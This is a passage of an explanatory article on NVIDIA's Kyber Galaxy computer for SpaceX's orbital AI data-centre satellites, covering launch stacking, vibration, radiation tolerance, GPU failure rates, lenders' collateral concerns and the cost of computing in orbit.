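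| $19 | Both stages fly 100 times | $19,000 | 0.3% |

Forethought estimates that orbital data centres would cost about as much as those on Earth if launches cost around $100 per kilogram. At that price, making the computer a tonne lighter saves $100,000, less than 2% of the computer's price. The lighter package saves more when launch prices are higher, but orbital computing can't yet compete at those prices.

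NVIDIA is nevertheless aiming for a larger weight reduction than Forethought expected in May. The study's middle scenario assumed that hardware for orbit would be 17% lighter than its equivalent on Earth, and its most optimistic scenario assumed 54%. Kyber Galaxy would be 67% lighter, although Forethought's percentages may also cover parts of the cooling system.

### Stacking satellites in a rocket

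No published drawing shows where the computer sits inside AI1 or how the satellites fit into Starship. SpaceX has confirmed the unfolding radiators, the redundant pumping loops and the choice of a 72-GPU computer. The account here of how a flat box affects stacking, vibration, balance and piping is based on general spacecraft engineering and assumed dimensions.

SpaceX builds its Starlink satellites flat so that many can share a launch. It planned to carry 26 of the V3 model on one flight, according to International Business Times' *10 Things You Must Know About Starship Flight 14* (2026). If SpaceX also stacks its AI1 satellites, the thickest part of each determines how many fit.

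A fair comparison is with the ground rack turned on its side, which makes it 600 mm thick (its normal width) instead of more than 2 metres. If each satellite's structure adds 100 mm, a 12-metre stack would hold 17 satellites with a rack inside or 24 with a 400 mm box. The gain is about 40%, even though 48U is more than five times the height of 9U.

The gain disappears if another part of the satellite is thicker than the computer. The larger AI1 would have an estimated 1,000 m² of solar panel, which would make 50 layers if folded into a 20 m² package. At 5 mm per layer, the package would be 250 mm thick and could lie beside the computer, but at 10 mm it would be 500 mm thick, and a flatter computer would no longer help.

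Mass can also limit the number of satellites per launch. Forethought puts the payload of a reusable Starship at 150 tonnes, enough for about 42 satellites of 3.6 tonnes or 33 of 4.6 tonnes. A single stack would reach the rocket's height limit at 24 satellites, well before the mass limit. If SpaceX could fit two stacks side by side, mass would become the limit, and saving a tonne on each computer would let the rocket carry about nine more satellites.

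### Vibration, balance and connections

During launch, the computer presses on its mounting brackets with a force equal to its mass times the acceleration. At six times the Earth's gravity, a 1.5-tonne computer exerts about 88 kilonewtons and a 0.5-tonne one about 29. The lighter computer can therefore have lighter brackets, and the 0.5-tonne figure doesn't include that saving in mass.

Stiffness matters because every structure has natural frequencies at which it vibrates easily. If the rocket shakes a satellite at one of them, the movement builds up. For a simple weight on a spring, the natural frequency is:

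f = (1 ÷ 2π) × √(k ÷ m)

Here k is the stiffness and m the mass. Engineers try to keep the lowest natural frequency above the frequencies at which the rocket shakes most strongly, so a stiff, light computer is easier to carry. The stiffness of an upright column fixed at its base falls with the cube of its height, so a 400 mm column is about 150 times as stiff as a 2,134 mm column with the same cross-section. The advantage in a satellite would be far smaller, because engineers would lay a tall rack down and fasten it in several places.

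The midplane needs particular care because it stands between two sets of heavy trays, and vibration could make thousands of contacts rub against each other or briefly separate. The case has to hold the trays firmly enough that none of their weight rests on the connectors.

A lighter computer also makes the satellite easier to balance. A thruster turns the satellite if its line of thrust misses the centre of mass, and the control system then has to correct the turn. If the computer sits one metre from the centre of an otherwise balanced satellite, a 0.5-tonne computer moves the centre of mass by 14 cm, and a 1.5-tonne one moves it by 33 cm. SpaceX could offset either shift by moving other heavy parts, such as the battery, but a lighter computer leaves more freedom in where to put them.

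Only a small part of the coolant's route is inside the computer. Buntz cites reports of 30-metre radiator panels on the more powerful AI1. A pipe with an inner diameter of 50 mm holds about 2 kg of water per metre, so supply and return pipes along a 30-metre panel would hold roughly 120 kg. Shortening the two vertical pipes beside the trays from 2 metres to 40 cm saves only about 6 kg. The flat box may help more by giving designers a long edge where they can group the connections, with coolant on the side nearest the radiators and power on the side nearest the solar wings. All 27 trays still need an inlet and an outlet, so 54 joints must not leak.

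### Radiation and flipped bits

NVIDIA also made changes unrelated to the computer's size. 凤凰网 reports that the company redid the thermal, mechanical and electrical design, and TechSpot lists radiation tolerance, recovery from flipped bits and low-outgassing materials as changes.

Charged particles from the Sun and deep space can pass through a chip and leave enough charge to change a stored 0 to a 1. Such a "single-event upset" corrupts data without damaging the chip. Memory with error-correcting code stores extra check bits, which are used to identify a changed bit. A common scheme adds eight check bits to every 64 bits of data, enough to correct one wrong bit and detect two.

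Errors in a calculation are harder to catch. One way to catch them is lockstep processing, in which two chips perform the same calculation and compare results. SiliconANGLE (2026) suggested in March that NVIDIA's earlier Space-1 Vera Rubin Module might support it, because a picture of the module appeared to show two chips. Running Kyber Galaxy's GPUs in lockstep pairs would halve its useful computing power. NVIDIA projects 3.6 exaflops for Kyber Galaxy, the same as for the ground rack, so that figure must count all 72 GPUs as working separately.

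GeekRadar notes that if errors stop the computer, the effect on queued work depends on how often that happens as well as on whether the machine recovers. If each GPU had a serious error once every 100 days, a job using all 72 would stop about every 33 hours. The computer would lose 0.5% of its time if restarting took ten minutes, and about 8% if it took three hours. These numbers are illustrative because NVIDIA has given no error rate.

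A particle strike can do lasting harm by causing a latch-up, in which it opens a path for current through the chip that stays open. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Radiation, Temperature, Power Challenges For Chips In Space* calls this a permanent fault without recovery and recommends radiation-hardened devices. But a protective circuit can sometimes save the chip by cutting the power before the current burns it out.

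Kyber Galaxy uses the same GPU and CPU models as the ground rack, so it is probably more accurate to call it radiation-tolerant than radiation-hardened, although 凤凰网 uses the Chinese term for hardening. Mobility Engineering's *Edge computing advances enable smarter spacecraft and satellites in orbit* explains how the electronics company Mercury Systems distinguishes the two. Hardened parts use special materials and manufacturing processes and are meant for deep space. Tolerant electronics rely on shielding, redundancy or error correction to cope with moderate radiation.

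The smaller package does make shielding lighter. A box of 900 by 1,420 by 400 mm has a surface of about 4.4 m², compared with 9.1 m² for the standard rack's 48U, so an extra 2 mm of aluminium would add 24 kg instead of 49 kg. This layer would stop many low-energy particles, but not the most energetic ones.

Low-outgassing materials protect the rest of the satellite. In a vacuum, plastics, glues and cable insulation slowly release vapours, which can condense on solar cells, sensors and radiators. The resulting film on a radiator may darken in sunlight and absorb more heat. In a common test, engineers heat a sample to 125°C in a vacuum for 24 hours. The material passes if it loses no more than 1% of its mass and no more than 0.1% condenses on a cooler plate nearby. Replacing more than 5,000 cables with a board removes a lot of insulation that would otherwise have to pass this test.

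### When a part fails in orbit

Forethought assumes that an orbital data centre loses 9% of its computing power each year to chip failures, latch-ups and mechanical faults. After five years, the length of its planning cycle, 62% would be left, or 45 working GPUs in a 72-GPU computer. Forethought acknowledges that the true rate could be higher or lower.

Neither company appears to have published a plan for handling failed GPUs. An operator could keep some GPUs in reserve, for example by running models that need only 64 of the 72. If 9% of the GPUs failed each year, the eight spares would last about 15 months. Forethought expects companies to accept the losses and launch replacement satellites. It estimates that this would require nearly 40% more launches, solar panels, radiators and other supporting hardware over five years.

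AI1's power limit partly offsets the loss from failed GPUs, because the remaining GPUs can use the power that the failed ones no longer draw. The average of 175 kW, minus 50 kW for other parts, leaves about 1,740 watts for each of 72 GPUs. Once 54 are left, after about three years at Forethought's rate, each could run continuously at its maximum of 2,300 watts, provided the solar panels and radiators still worked as well as at launch. Each would then do more work, though not in proportion to the extra power.

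How much the satellite loses depends on which part fails. A dead GPU removes one of 72, and a dead compute tray removes four. Because every GPU connects to every switch chip, if one of the nine switch trays failed, each GPU would lose a ninth of its NVLink bandwidth but stay connected to the others, as long as the software can route traffic around the failed tray.

In the midplane, a single broken trace would affect only one connection between a GPU and a switch chip, but a crack across the board or a short circuit could disable the whole computer. A technician could replace the board on the ground, but in orbit the computer would be lost even if the rest of the satellite still worked. The board has no chips, so it should be less likely to fail than the trays, and testing should catch most manufacturing faults. Repeated heating and cooling could still break a weak via after launch, so SpaceX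 has good reason to put each board through many temperature cycles first.

### Lenders and GPUs in orbit

Nobody can repair or repossess a GPU in orbit. In November the Financial Times reported that lenders behind a $43 billion SpaceX debt package wanted the GPUs used as collateral to stay on Earth. According to a summary of that report in *SpaceX Lenders Horrified at Elon’s Genius Idea* (Wilkins, 2026), the lenders would regard any chips in orbit as practically lost, and an earlier proposal contained wording that would have let them challenge a launch. The terms of the final agreement are not public.

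Another company buys the chips and leases them to SpaceX for five years in return for quarterly payments, according to Morales (2026) in *Lenders back SpaceX's $43 billion Nvidia GPU deal*. The "hell-or-high-water" lease obliges SpaceX to pay whatever happens, but it may lack a written guarantee that the chips will stay on the ground. Morales reports that the lenders want to be sure they could still sell the chips after a default.

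None of this shows that SpaceX intends to launch those particular GPUs, and it could buy the ones for its satellites separately. At $5.6 million per computer, 1% of the $43 billion would pay for about 77 systems, so the first few satellites would hardly affect the collateral. The effect could be more serious if SpaceX reaches the "significant scale" that Musk has promised for 2028.

Wilkins goes further than the Financial Times report and writes that humanity is decades, if not centuries, away from orbital data centres. That is hard to reconcile with Forethought's report that a Chinese constellation has 12 working satellites and has run Alibaba's Qwen3 language model in orbit, although on a far smaller scale than SpaceX plans.

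### Whether computing in orbit can pay

Musk's case for computing in space depends on cheap launches and steady sunlight. In NVIDIA's announcement he said that "the most economically compelling place to put compute will be space" and that doing it at scale requires full reuse of Starship. He has also said that power and cooling now limit the growth of AI outside China more than the supply of chips does. A satellite has its own solar panels, which avoids the years-long wait for a grid connection. In February Musk predicted that within five years SpaceX would launch more AI computing power each year than the total then operating on Earth.

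Forethought supports part of this argument. A solar panel in a suitable orbit produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground. The study compares the cost of one gigawatt of computing over five years:

| Scenario | Cost over five years |
|---|---|
| On Earth, connected to the grid | $37.6 billion |
| On Earth, with its own solar panels and gas backup | $36.8 billion |
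| In orbit, launch at $250 per kg | $48.2 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $100 per kg | $35.0 billion |
| In orbit, launch at $50 per kg | $30.3 billion |

Orbit costs 28% more than the grid-connected data centre in the first of the three orbital scenarios and 19% less in the last. The computing hardware costs $25.6 billion in every case, so even free electricity can't make orbital computing much cheaper. Forethought expects orbit to become competitive within three to five years if Starship stays on schedule, but thinks it is unlikely to supply a meaningful share of computing before 2030 unless AI transforms the economy first.

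SpaceX was more cautious with investors. In its securities filing of 20 May 2026, it said that the orbital data-centre programme relied on "unproven technologies, or technologies that do not exist", according to Buntz. It put the first deployment "as early as 2028", later than the date Musk gave in August. Companies list every serious risk in such filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the wording doesn't mean that SpaceX expects to fail. Musk's public statements, though, are biased towards optimism. NVIDIA isn't neutral either, because it sells the chips and, as 凤凰网 reports, became a major SpaceX shareholder through an earlier investment in Musk's AI company xAI.

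SpaceX has applied to the US communications regulator for permission to operate up to a million computing satellites. Amazon, which is building a rival satellite network and would benefit from a refusal, objected to the scale of the plan. It calculated that if each satellite lasts five years, keeping a million in service would take about 200,000 replacements a year, or 550 a day, each of which would need radiation, vacuum, vibration and functional tests before launch. At 42 satellites per Starship, the replacements alone would require about 13 launches a day.

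The satellites also need work that is worth doing in orbit. Forethought expects limited bandwidth between satellites to restrict them, at least at first, to inference, which means running finished models rather than training new ones. TechSpot considers analysing satellite images a more concrete use than serving users on Earth, because processing images in orbit reduces the data sent down. GeekRadar points out that the European Space Agency's Φsat-2 satellite already identifies cloud-covered images on board. But that task needs far less computing than 72 GPUs provide, and a Starmind satellite would first have to receive the images from the satellites that took them.
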